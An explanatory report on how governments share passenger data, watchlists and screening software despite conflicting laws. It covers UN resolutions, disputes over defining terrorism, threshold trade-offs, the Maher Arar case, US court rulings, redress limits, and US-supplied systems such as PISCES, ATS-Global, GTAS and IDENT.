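# Aligning one AI system to many governments with conflicting laws: the record of shared border screening

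## How shared border screening works and where national laws conflict

In shared border screening, several governments use common watchlists, passenger data or software to decide which travellers to stop, question or report. The practice spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States began pressing other countries to collect data on air passengers. By 2024 around 60 states ran systems that took in both passport and booking data, according to Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe.

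These governments share data and software but have different laws. They disagree about who counts as a terrorist, what an official may infer from a passport, how long to keep a traveler's booking data and what the state owes a person it stops by mistake. In work on AI alignment, a principal is a party whose instructions or interests a system ought to serve. A shared screening system has many principals, and each has its own rights regime, meaning the constitutional, statutory and treaty rules that limit what a state may do to a person, and the courts that enforce them. This raises the question of whose rules the system should follow when they conflict.

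The problem also arises without machine learning. Many of the older systems only compare names or apply rules that an official typed in, and the governments that shared them still had to decide whose list and whose rules to use.

### From booking to border

Suppose a woman books a flight from Nairobi to Madrid through a travel agent. The booking creates a passenger name record, or PNR. *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur*, which Fionnuala Ní Aoláin published in October 2023 as the United Nations' expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, lists what a PNR typically holds: the date of reservation, billing address and contact details, travel agency, itinerary, companions, baggage, seat number and dietary preferences. Most of this is whatever the person making the booking typed in.

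Advance passenger information (API) is a shorter and more reliable dataset. The airline usually reads it from the machine-readable zone of the passport. It contains the woman's name, date of birth, gender and nationality, the country that issued her document, and the flight.

The airline typically sends the passenger name record (PNR) to the authorities of the arrival state twice before departure. It can send advance passenger information (API) in two ways. In a batch system, it sends the whole passenger list at about the time boarding closes, so on a flight from Nairobi to Spain, the Spanish authorities can do little until the plane lands. In an interactive system, it sends each passenger's data at check-in, and the authorities can order the airline not to let a passenger board while she is still at the desk in Nairobi.

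Both sets of data go to a Passenger Information Unit, the national office that analyses them. A program there checks the woman's name, date of birth or passport number against watchlists, which name people to stop, question or report. The program also applies screening rules, which are conditions or models that flag travellers whose data fit a pattern, even if they are on no watchlist. Statewatch gives the example of a rule that selects every male passenger between 18 and 35 on a particular route. National authorities have told the European Commission of subtler indicators, such as a booking through an agency that traffickers use, or a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

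A match with an entry or a rule is a hit. An officer reviews the hit and either dismisses it or passes it to the border police, who may let the traveler through, question, search or arrest them, or refuse them entry. A hit is a false positive if the traveler is not the person sought or poses no relevant risk.

The type of automation that produces a hit matters a good deal. Name matching compares a traveller's details with those on a list and tolerates small differences, because one Arabic or Russian name can have several Latin spellings. The contested judgment is in the list, and the program only finds people on it. With a hand-written rule, an analyst states the conditions, and anyone with access can read them and see, for example, that the rule selects young men. Developers fit a learned model to past cases, and it turns a traveller's data into a score using weights that no official chose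 one by one. A model fitted to one country's terrorism arrests would apply that country's idea of terrorism in every other country that used it, and reading the program would not reveal this.

According to Ní Aoláin, governments use API chiefly to find people already on lists, and PNR to predict and investigate. It is harder to establish how far prediction has moved from written rules to learned models. In 2015 Spain's interior ministry asked for a PNR system that would score risk, detect changes in behaviour and map "networks of relations", but Statewatch notes that the project did not go ahead in that form, so the specification is evidence only of what officials wanted. The EU Court of Justice has since ruled out self-learning models for PNR screening.

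### How screening became a duty for every state

For more than a decade after 2001, collecting passenger data was voluntary for states, though the United States often pressed them to do it. The UN Security Council made it mandatory over three resolutions.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2178 in September 2014, when the UN counted more than 13,000 foreign fighters from over 80 countries in Syria's jihadist groups. In the full text, included in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014), the Council only "calls upon" states to require advance passenger information (API) from airlines, which is a request. The stated purpose is to detect people on the UN's Al-Qaida sanctions list. One committee decided who was on that list, so every state would be looking for the same people for this purpose.

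In December 2017, the UN Security Council made several border screening measures binding on all UN members by adopting *Resolution 2396 (2017)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution "decides" that states "shall" require advance passenger information (API) from airlines, develop the capability to collect and analyse passenger name records (PNR), build watchlists of "known and suspected terrorists", and collect biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs. In the meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American delegate welcomed the change, saying that all countries, "not just a few", would now use passenger data to identify both known and previously unknown people.

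The third text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2482 (2019)*, again requests rather than requires, but it widens the purpose. Passenger data should now also help officials find links between terrorists and organised crime, and prosecute organised crime "whether domestic or transnational". States had justified the system by the threat of returning fighters, but it could now also be used for ordinary policing.

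All three resolutions require states to respect human rights law, but as Ní Aoláin observes, the Council gave no specific methods for doing so beyond a reference to the largely technical standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The UN has since offered states screening software called goTravel, but each government still has to supply the list.

The 2017 resolution obliges every state to list terrorists but does not define terrorism. Resolution 2178 describes a "foreign terrorist fighter" as someone who travels abroad to commit, plan or train for "terrorist acts", but the Council did not define those either. States did not need a definition when their task was to find people on the UN's own list, but once each state had to write its own list, it had to rely on its own law.

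### Who goes on the list

States have tried to agree on a legal definition of terrorism for nearly a century. According to the United Nations' *Human Rights, Terrorism and Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the General Assembly set up a committee in 1996 whose work led to negotiations on a comprehensive convention, but the talks stalled over the definition. States have instead made treaties on particular crimes and written national definitions, which vary even more than regional ones.

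There is some common ground on what counts as terrorism. Security Council Resolution 1566 of 2004 describes acts that meet three conditions: they are intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages; they aim to spread terror or coerce a government or international organisation; and they are already offences under the terrorism treaties. The UN's human rights office treats this description as authoritative guidance. National legislatures can still define terrorism more broadly, and many do.

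The disagreement over how to define terrorism affects who could be put on a watchlist. In January 2026 Ben Saul, who succeeded Ní Aoláin, proposed a narrow model definition. As summarised in Melissa Fuhrer's *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (2026), it would cover only crimes that intentionally cause death or serious injury or involve hostage-taking. Property damage would count only if it were a direct means of killing or injuring, and protest that causes no death would be exempt. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN objected that several terrorism treaties also cover acts meant to cause extensive destruction or major economic loss. A man who blows up an unstaffed power station at night could be a terrorist, and belong on a watchlist, under this broader reading but not under Saul's definition.

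At the debate on Saul's report in March 2026, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states, asked for a definition of terrorism that excludes the legitimate struggle of people under occupation. Algeria's delegate recalled that others had once called his country's liberation movement terrorist. More precise wording will not settle this dispute, because governments disagree about whether the same fighter is a terrorist or a lawful combatant.

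Agreement does not look close. In 2026 the General Assembly had to vote on its counter-terrorism strategy, which it had previously adopted by consensus. The vote was 140 to 3, with one abstention (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*). The draft convention went back to the Assembly's legal committee that October (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*).

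When governments share watchlists, they act on each other's entries even though they disagree about who should be listed. *Precog in a Box*, a post on the travel-rights blog Papers, Please!, argues that a government receiving a foreign entry usually can't evaluate the basis for it and will act on it anyway. The blog is a campaigning source and goes too far when it describes states as compelled to accept such entries, since the Council only "encourages" them to share. But its concern about evidence is sound, because a name and date of birth don't show which definition the listing country used.

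### Which data and traits a rule may use

Nationality is a standard field in API, so any government can write a rule around it. The Council warned in the 2017 resolution against profiling on "any discriminatory ground prohibited by international law". Nationality is hard to classify under that standard because states lawfully distinguish between nationalities when they issue visas, but a list of nationalities can also be a proxy for religion or ethnicity.

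After 2001, courts in the United States and Germany ruled differently on security programmes that selected people partly by nationality. From 2002 an American programme, NSEERS, required adult men and older boys visiting from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to register with the immigration authorities. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2008. German police forces searched public registers for young Muslim men who were current or former students and had ties to certain countries by birth or nationality. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police could run such a search only to meet a concrete danger, and that the general threat since September 2001 was not enough. Neither programme screened airline data, and the German judges objected more to the search as a whole than to its use of nationality. Even so, a supplier (the state, organisation or company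 that provides a system to governments) could not assume that one nationality-based rule would be lawful in both countries.

### Where to set the threshold

Every screening method has a threshold, such as how close a spelling must be, how many indicators must coincide, or how high a score must rise. A worked example with invented figures shows why setting the threshold is not a technical choice, though it looks like one.

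Take 10 million travellers, of whom 100 are real targets, and two possible settings of the same system.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets detected | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other travellers flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Targets found | 90 | 70 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 30 |
| False positives | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Hits that are correct | about 1 in 112 | about 1 in 15 |

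More than 99% of the hits at the looser setting are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only one in a thousand. This is because the base rate, the share of targets among all travellers, is so low that false hits far outnumber correct ones.

Moving to the stricter setting spares about 9,000 innocent people and lets 20 more targets through, or 450 people spared for each additional target missed. The looser setting is therefore better only if missing one target does more than 450 times as much harm as one false positive. Testing the software cannot determine how these harms compare. A government that has just suffered an attack may put the ratio in the thousands, while one whose courts treat a wrongful stop as a serious injury may put it far lower, so the two may choose different settings even if both read the table correctly.

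Two countries may need different thresholds even if their values are the same. If one country has 10 targets among its 10 million travellers instead of 100, the stricter setting misses only two more targets than the looser one, so the looser setting is better only if *M* exceeds 4,500 times *F*. If the ratio of *M* to *F* is the same in both countries and lies between 450 and 4,500, a single threshold is wrong for at least one of them.

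Legislatures can also constrain the threshold indirectly by limiting how long records are kept. A rule that flags anyone with three trips to a conflict region in two years needs two years of records. The EU's 2016 PNR directive let states keep the data for five years, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that after six months they may keep a passenger's records only if objective evidence connects that passenger to terrorism or serious crime. Statewatch reports that most member states have not made the changes the court required. Under its 2012 agreement with the EU, the United States may hold PNR from European flights in an active database for up to five years and in a dormant one for up to ten more, so its analysts can count trips that EU states should already have deleted from their records.

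### What a hit leads to

The harm from a false positive depends on what officials do next and whether the traveller can get the error corrected. Redress is the legal term for a procedure that lets people learn of, contest and correct a record or decision. Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's common border law, anyone refused entry has a right to appeal. In the United States, an immigration officer can order the immediate removal of many foreigners who arrive without valid documents, and most of them have no right to an administrative appeal under the statute.

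Interactive API complicates both positions because the woman in Nairobi may never reach the border where such rights begin. Statewatch argues that stopping people before departure relieves states of obligations they would owe to someone on their territory. It adds that some states may not let foreigners see, correct or delete their data. Where states do allow this, it says, travellers face a foreign language and an unfamiliar legal system, often without legal aid.

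Redress affects where the threshold should be set. If a wrongly flagged traveller can clear her name in an afternoon, *F* is small and a loose threshold may be defensible. *F* is many times larger if she cannot find out why the airline turned her away and the same hit recurs on every later trip. A government that offers no appeal therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence before it acts, and a threshold chosen for a country with working redress will be too loose for one without it.

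## The US terrorist watchlist and the case of Maher Arar

The United States keeps a central terrorist watchlist and shares parts of it with more than 60 other governments, according to the court record in *Elhady v. Kable*, a lawsuit that 23 American citizens brought over the list. The software only matches travellers against entries that officials have approved, but a mistaken suspicion can still do great harm once a second or third government acts on it. The most thoroughly documented example is the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom the United States sent to Syria in 2002 after Canadian police had wrongly linked him to al-Qaida.

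### How a person gets on the list

Before 2003, federal agencies kept separate lists and did not always compare them. President George W. Bush ordered the agencies to combine their lists. The FBI runs the office that keeps the combined list, and that office has been called the Threat Screening Center since March 2025.

Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies nominate people for the list, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nominations concerning international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger classified database of suspects called TIDE. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. Staff at the Threat Screening Center then accept or reject each nomination. The evidence may come from foreign partners, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), so another government's suspicions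 can lead to a US listing.

The usual test for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. The nominator must point to specific information that, taken as a whole, suggests the person engages in terrorism, has done so or intends to, or helps with it or prepares for it. American police need the same level of suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, and more to make an arrest. Officials may not list someone solely for their religion, ethnicity or constitutionally protected speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel* (2016).

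The same document gives the official definition of a "known terrorist", which includes anyone whom American or foreign authorities have arrested for or charged with a crime related to terrorism. A government that charges a peaceful opponent with terrorism can therefore make that person fit the American definition, although US analysts may still refuse the nomination.

Reviewers rejected 14,183 (0.9%) of the 1,558,710 nominations to the watchlist that agencies made from fiscal year 2009 to 2013. The review was probably stricter than this figure suggests, because officials also use the word "nomination" for a proposal to update or delete an entry. In 2016 an entry needed only a surname and one other identifying detail, such as a first name or date of birth, which made false positives likely for people with common names.

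The consequences of being listed depend on which part of the watchlist a person is in. People on the No Fly List are barred from flights to, from or over the United States. To put someone on it, the government needs an additional ground, such as a threat to an aircraft. People on the Selectee List get extra screening at the airport. For most others, being listed mainly affects visas, immigration and border checks. GAO also describes "exceptions", who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have some connection to a person who does. Officials use these entries mainly in immigration and visa screening.

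The government does not regularly publish the size of the list. The FBI gave a figure of about 800,000 people in 2014, roughly double the number in 2008. Government filings in *Elhady* put the figure at about 1.2 million people in June 2017, including about 4,600 US citizens or permanent residents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) cites media reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023.

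In 2025 the list grew because the government changed who counts as a terrorist. President Trump's administration designated several Latin American cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. The National Counterterrorism Center added more than 21,000 names within a month of starting to look for their members and associates, according to *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office later put the total at about 35,000. The Washington Times (2025) reported that officers at official border crossings had been finding about five migrants on the watchlist each month, but found more than 268 a month in April and May. This number could rise without the travellers becoming any more dangerous. A partner government whose law treats a drug gang as ordinary criminals may now receive its members'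 names from a terrorist watchlist.

### How entries reach other systems and other governments

Once the centre accepts an entry, the software sends it to other agencies within seconds. Consular officers see it in the system they use for visas and passports, and border officers see it in TECS, the main database at ports of entry. A program called Secure Flight compares airline passengers with the No Fly and Selectee lists. Each agency gets only the part of the list that fits its legal powers.

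To protect classified sources, the exported record leaves out the evidence, so even an American officer who gets a hit cannot judge how good the reasons for the listing are.

Foreign governments get watchlist entries through agreements with the United States. Canada and Australia have had their own channels, called TUSCAN and TACTICS respectively. It is hard for outsiders to establish how widely entries are shared. *Mislabeled as a Threat* (2023), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, described the extent of sharing beyond the federal government as unclear.

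The United States and Canada also exchange lookouts, which are records that tell border officers to stop a particular person for questioning or inspection. In a letter, the Department of Homeland Security (2007) lists a memorandum that the two countries' border agencies signed around 9 March 2005 to automate the exchange of lookouts and to exchange API. Automated exchange saves officers from having to write a request to the other country each time and explain why it should look for the person, but it also removes a point at which someone might notice a weak case.

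Canada's privacy commissioner found in a 2006 audit that Canadian border officers often shared information verbally with their American counterparts, without the written request the rules required.

### What Canadian police passed on about Arar

Arar was born in Syria, moved to Canada as a teenager and was a citizen of both countries. In October 2001, Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officers who were watching Abdullah Almalki saw him meet Arar at an Ottawa café. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led Canada's public inquiry, described what followed in *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006).

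The investigators regarded Arar as a person of interest, someone who might have useful information. But when they asked US Customs to enter lookouts for him and his wife, Monia Mazigh, they described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaida. O'Connor found no basis for describing either of them this way. Other RCMP documents exaggerated Arar's importance to the investigation, and one placed him near Washington on 11 September 2001, when he was in San Diego.

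RCMP policy required officers to check that information was relevant and reliable before sharing it, and to attach caveats, which are written conditions forbidding the recipient to use the information for other purposes or pass it on without permission. In April 2002 the investigators gave American agencies their entire case database on compact discs, without screening it for relevance or attaching caveats. Some of them believed that the caveat rule no longer applied after the September 11 attacks, although senior officers told the inquiry that they had never suspended it.

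Canada's safeguards therefore failed before any foreign official acted. Proper caveats would have required American officials to ask Canada before using its information in an immigration case, and Canada could have objected. But the caveats would not have corrected the false description, and American officials might have ignored them.

### Removal to Syria

American officers detained Arar on 26 September 2002, when he landed in New York on his way home from Tunisia. The RCMP then told the FBI, again misleadingly, that he had refused an interview earlier that year and had suddenly left Canada soon afterwards. He had in fact agreed to an interview on conditions that his lawyer set. On 4 October the RCMP also told the FBI, accurately, that it could not show a link between Arar and al-Qaida, but this did not stop the process that the earlier labels had helped to start.

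The US immigration service decided, partly on classified evidence, that Arar belonged to al-Qaida. He asked to go to Canada, but officials chose Syria, where he had not lived since he was 17.

American law forbids sending anyone to a country where they will more likely than not face torture. In *The Removal of a Canadian Citizen to Syria* (2008), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the immigration service sent Arar to Syria after concluding that he would probably face torture there. The service relied on assurances that he would be safe, but the inspector general could not clearly determine who had given them on Syria's behalf and found no sign that anyone had checked whether they were valid. Officials had scheduled a crucial interview for a Sunday evening and notified his lawyer by leaving a message on her office phone.

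The American safeguard identified the danger, but officials set its result aside. On 8 October they flew Arar to Jordan, and he was driven from there to Syria.

Syrian military intelligence held Arar for almost a year, most of it in an underground cell about two metres long and less than one metre wide. In the first weeks interrogators beat him with an electrical cable until he falsely confessed to having trained in Afghanistan. Syria's constitution prohibited torture, but nobody in the prison enforced the ban. Stephen Toope, a law professor whom O'Connor appointed to examine Arar's account, concluded that Syrian officials had tortured him.

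Canada failed a second time when its ambassador brought home a summary of the confession and the foreign ministry gave it to the RCMP and Canada's intelligence service without warning them that it was probably the product of torture. The RCMP now had what looked like foreign confirmation of a suspicion that had started with Canadian police.

### The inquiry's findings and the American response

Syria released Arar in October 2003. O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security. He also found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in the American decision to send Arar to Syria, but considered it very likely that the Americans had relied on RCMP information. He could not be certain because the United States declined to give evidence.

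In January 2007 Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised to Arar, and Canada paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars plus legal costs. In 2019 Parliament addressed part of the problem with a law requiring the government to issue directions against sharing information when doing so would create a substantial risk of mistreatment.

Canada had meanwhile removed Arar from its own lookout list and asked the United States to do the same. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security refused, writing that they had information independent of what Canada had supplied. Stockwell Day, the Canadian minister responsible, had seen the American file and said that nothing in it justified keeping Arar on the list. The file is secret, so the public cannot tell who was right. Canada could withdraw the false description it had supplied, but it could not control what the United States did next.

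Arar also sued American officials. A federal court dismissed the case in 2006, and the full appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal 7 to 4 in 2009. The majority did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. It held that Congress, not the courts, would have to create any right to damages in a case that would require judges to examine foreign policy and classified intelligence. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2010.

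### What American courts have required since

American judges have been more willing to require better procedures for people on the list, particularly American citizens.

The clearest example of a simple mistake is *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. In January 2005, police handcuffed and held Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. Her watchlist nomination form had asked an FBI agent to tick the lists on which she should not be placed, but he ticked the ones he meant to use. According to the trial judge, William Alsup, the agent had intended to put her name into the visa system and the channels for sharing names with Canada and Australia, but put her on the No Fly List instead. He learned of his error nearly nine years later, when her lawyers questioned him.

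In 2014 Judge Alsup ordered the government to trace the mistake through its records and correct it. He compared an entry that spreads between databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". His order covered the US government's records, and an American judge has no authority over a Canadian or Australian database.

Later that year, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon held that the government had violated the due process rights of 13 US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly. The government would neither confirm that they were on the No Fly List nor give reasons, so they had nothing specific to rebut. In 2015 it began telling citizens and permanent residents it had barred from boarding whether they were on the list, and giving reasons where it thought it could. An appeals court accepted the revised procedure in 2019.

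*Elhady v. Kable* concerned people who could fly but faced repeated searches and long delays. A trial judge ruled in their favour in 2019, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that these burdens did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects. The government therefore owes much less explanation to people on the main list than to citizens on the No Fly List.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the narrower question of whether a lawsuit over the No Fly List could continue after the government removed the plaintiff from the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he became an informant, and that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. The government removed him during the lawsuit, promised not to relist him based on the information it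 then had, and argued that the case was over. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the promise did not show that the government would not relist him if he did the same things again. The Court did not decide whether his original listing was lawful.

### Redress, and the copies it does not reach

A traveller who suspects an error can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program at the Department of Homeland Security. If the problem concerns the watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews the entry with the agencies involved. If officers have confused the traveller with someone on the list, the department can issue the traveller a number to enter when booking flights and add them to a "Cleared List" that airport security uses. Border officers can create a similar override.

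GAO counted about 20,000 applications submitted by US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist.

| Outcome of the 289 applications | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Confused with someone on the list | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

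Officials removed or downgraded 97 of the 268 people (36%) who remain after excluding the 21 cases of confusion. This does not prove that 36% of all entries are wrong, because people with good grounds may be more likely to complain, and an entry may have been justified when officials made it. But 36% is a high rate of change for a list that the government says it reviews regularly. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies to help prevent and correct such problems.

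The fuller procedure that followed *Latif* is open only to US citizens and permanent residents whom the government has barred from boarding flights. Nine people used it to ask for reasons during the period that GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases remained open. A foreigner in Arar's position can file an ordinary application but has no right to the fuller procedure.

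Even a successful application does not correct copies of the watchlist held abroad. The Cleared List and the booking number work only in American systems. A border officer in another country who checks a local copy does not consult either, so an innocent traveller whose name resembles a listed one can keep being flagged. If the United States deletes an entry, it can notify its partners, but each decides under its own law what to do with its copy.

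By then the partner may also have its own records. An officer who stops a traveller because of an American entry may write a report, open a file or tell a third government. Within the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's passenger-targeting software also drew on records of earlier secondary inspections, according to a 2006 document the department released. A stop caused by a mistaken entry could therefore create a record that remained after officials had corrected the entry.

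Copies can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an officer thinks that one in 1,000 travellers of a certain kind is a terrorist, and that a terrorist is 50 times as likely as an innocent person to be named in a foreign report. One such report raises the probability to about 5%. A second, independent report would raise it to about 71%, but a report copied from the first would leave it at about 5%. An officer who sees the two entries without the evidence behind them cannot tell whether the second is a copy.

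### The case for secrecy and a low standard

The government mainly defends secrecy by arguing that telling suspects their watchlist status could reveal how investigators found them and allow them to change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. This is a good reason not to tell someone under active investigation, but a weaker one for denying every traveller an answer. Since 2015 the government has told some Americans that they are on the No Fly List, so it evidently accepts that it can sometimes manage disclosure. Secrecy also concealed the FBI agent's error in Ibrahim's case, which involved no source or method worth protecting.

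The argument for a low standard is that officials often have only fragments of information before an attack. In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab warned the American embassy in Nigeria about his son. Officials entered him in the TIDE database but judged the information insufficient to put him on the watchlist. On 25 December Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A looser standard might have led to a search before he boarded. The government later created the Expanded Selectee List so that more people on the watchlist would get extra screening.

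Reasonable suspicion is a defensible standard if a hit leads only to a bag search. But the standard also requires officials to remove entries that turn out to be wrong, and their record on this is poor. According to the legal website Just Security, a federal privacy board confirmed that the government prioritizes collecting new information over reviewing old entries. In its 2026 report, GAO found that 12 of the 26 state and local police bodies it interviewed did not consistently report encounters with people who might be on the list, although such reports could help keep entries accurate.

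The agency that adds a name to a shared watchlist does not control what other governments do with it. An American official may set the standard of evidence with an airport search in mind, but a partner government may use the same record to refuse the person entry, detain them or hand them to another state. Canadian investigators who wanted to question Arar wrote about him as though the worst that could follow was a border inspection. If an agency cannot limit how the recipient will act, it needs stronger evidence to share a name than to use it itself.

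## Screening systems the United States supplies to other governments

The United States gives many governments systems for checking travellers, in addition to sharing watchlist entries. Under PISCES, a programme begun in 1997, the State Department equips foreign border posts with computers and watchlist software. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) licenses ATS-Global, a version of the American passenger-targeting system, free of charge. GTAS does similar work, but CBP has published its source code and provided it to the World Customs Organization, which represents national customs services.

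PISCES mainly matches travellers against lists, while ATS-Global and GTAS also apply screening rules that officials write. PISCES can use face recognition software, which is usually trained on example photographs. The software only checks whether two images show the same person, and people still decide who is a suspect.

### PISCES at the border post

The Personal Identification Secure Comparison and Evaluation System (PISCES) uses data from cameras, fingerprint readers and passport scanners to compare each traveller with domestic and international watchlists, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *Somalia's biometric border overhaul signals deeper US engagement*. According to a 2025 US government report quoted in Statewatch's *Watchlists for the world*, the system was used in 22 countries and processed 300,000 travellers a day.

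The most detailed official account of who controls PISCES is *Terrorist Interdiction Program*, a White House budget office review from 2004 with updates to 2008. A government had to sign a memorandum of intent to cooperate with the United States before it received any equipment. The two sides agreed where the equipment would go, and the American programme office controlled ordering and installation. American officials then tracked how much each country used the system and treated usage as one measure of its cooperation.

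One country, which the review does not name, had stopped screening travellers with PISCES. Its government had not staffed the system properly, and an unreported fault was causing long delays. Screening resumed after the United States pressed the government to fix the staffing and dealt with the fault itself. The host country could evidently stop using PISCES, but the United States noticed and had enough influence to reverse the decision. It learned of the problem informally through its embassies, so the episode is not evidence that it could monitor the system remotely.

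Statewatch, citing State Department testimony, reports that the United States and the host government can share information about a known or suspected terrorist who appears at a border. The same testimony described travellers being checked against terrorism databases in other participating countries. These accounts do not establish whether the United States also receives records of ordinary travellers, whether PISCES comes preloaded with names supplied by the United States, or whether anyone in the US government can disable it.

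Somalia began adopting PISCES in June 2025, when American officials started training Somali immigration officers in Mogadishu and the government started installing the system at the city's airport. Somali officials said it would reinforce the country's sovereignty by giving them accurate data on everyone who enters or leaves. Such data would help a state that has struggled to control its borders. The officials also said the project included policies for responsible data use, but Biometric Update does not report which data, if any, Somalia agreed to send to the United States.

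### ATS-Global and GTAS before the flight

ATS-Global can flag travellers before they arrive because it uses advance passenger information and passenger name records. U.S. Customs and Border Protection describes the system in a slide presentation for prospective partners. A partner government receives the software and help connecting to airlines, and its officials write their own rules and watchlists. The software also searches for links between travellers, such as a shared phone number or email address, so analysts can find a suspect's associates who have no police record.

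CBP tells governments that they will "own and manage" their travel data and decide who else receives it. It also lists exchanging traveller data, targeting rules and results as a benefit of partnership. A government can therefore own its data and still send much of it to the United States. CBP does not explain in the slides how much a partner must share, where the system runs, whether American staff can see searches, or what happens to the software if the partnership ends.

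GTAS is easier to inspect because U.S. Customs and Border Protection has published its code. The repository, *Global Travel Assessment System* (2016), includes installation instructions and lists customs or revenue authorities in the Maldives, Pakistan and Uganda as users. Each government can enter its own risk criteria and watchlists. The documentation describes no transfer of data to the United States, and a programmer can check the published code for one. However, a government may have changed its own copy or may send data to the United States by another route.

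A government that runs GTAS on its own servers does not depend on CBP to keep the system running, but it may have to maintain the code itself. The last recorded change to the code was in December 2023, and the repository listed 308 open issues.

| | PISCES | ATS-Global | GTAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the data | Not clear from public accounts | Not stated, though CBP says governments "own and manage" it | The government that installs it, or a host it chooses |
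| Who writes the lists and rules | Host government, with international lists added | Receiving government | Receiving government |
| What the United States receives | Information on suspected terrorists; anything further is unclear | Whatever data, rules and results the partners agree to exchange | No transfer described |
| What the United States can see or switch off | It has monitored usage and supplies upgrades; no remote switch described | Not stated | No remote access described; CBP manages updates to the published code |

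### Fingerprints stored in the United States

The official record is much clearer on fingerprints. Under the Biometric Data Sharing Partnership, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can use American aid to build a biometric system for a government that lacks one. The new system stores its data in the department's own database, IDENT, according to the programme's privacy assessment (DHS, 2022). IDENT held information on at least 270 million people in 2022, and DHS has been developing a successor called HART.

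An officer in the partner country takes a traveller's fingerprints and sends them to the United States over an encrypted connection, with a code giving the reason for the search. The American database returns "match" or "no match", along with any information that DHS may share about a match. If the agreement with the partner allows it, the database keeps the fingerprints and the identity details sent with them, even when it finds no match. American officials can later search these records without asking the partner.

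DHS argues that this arrangement is practical because partners typically cannot handle the number of searches it would otherwise send them. The arrangement also reduces how often the two governments exchange personal data and lets the partner retrieve its own earlier records.

A person who crosses a partner country's border can end up in an American database without ever going near the United States. The retention period for law enforcement records is 75 years, although an agreement can set a shorter one. DHS lists collecting data on people who may never seek to travel to the United States as a privacy risk that it has only partly mitigated. Its main reassurance is that it will not use a person's data in decisions until it encounters that person.

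American law also determines what the partner learns. If the fingerprints belong to someone with special legal protection, such as an applicant for a visa for trafficking victims, the database normally returns "no match" even when it has found one. This protects vulnerable people, but the partner cannot be sure that "no match" means the person is not in the database. American officials may search the partner's records for purposes that include detecting crimes that count as felonies under US law. If a fingerprint is partial or unclear, American examiners decide whether it matches.

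DHS has considerable power to supervise the exchange. It can reject searches that lack an authorised purpose code, look for unusual changes in the number of searches, audit the partner and end the agreement. If the agreement ended, a partner that relies on IDENT for storage would presumably lose its matching service too. Yet DHS acknowledges that it has "no control over who a foreign partner chooses to enroll", beyond setting conditions in the agreement and checking afterwards.

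Correcting an error may require action in two countries. If a traveller persuades the partner government to correct a record, that government should notify DHS, preferably within 48 hours of finding the error, but DHS admits that it cannot guarantee this. A traveller can also apply to DHS's own redress programme, but someone who has never dealt with the United States may not know that DHS holds a record about them.

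Belize joined the partnership in July 2025, according to the Government of Belize's *Belize and United States of America Sign MOC* (2025). A reporter asked the foreign minister, Francis Fonseca, whether this meant mass collection of travellers' biometrics. He replied that Belize would collect data but share it only on request and on specific grounds, according to Biometric Update's *Belize US biometric data sharing agreement called digital colonialism*. This sounds different from automatic enrolment, but both accounts can be true because, according to the 2022 assessment, each partner decides whether DHS may keep records that do not match. Fonseca's description is accurate only if Belize withheld that permission.

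DEXIS Consulting Group, the contractor that designed Guatemala's migration platform MIROS GT, says that the platform connects directly to IDENT and the Biometric Data Sharing Partnership. MIROS GT is now being introduced at the capital's main airport. Biometric Update's *Washington's biometric border moves south* reports that the State Department has also sought a company to build a larger biometric system for Guatemala's migration agency. That system must be able to hold 160 million fingerprint records, 16 million facial records and 32 million iris records, which would cover about 16 million people with ten fingerprints, one face and two irises each.

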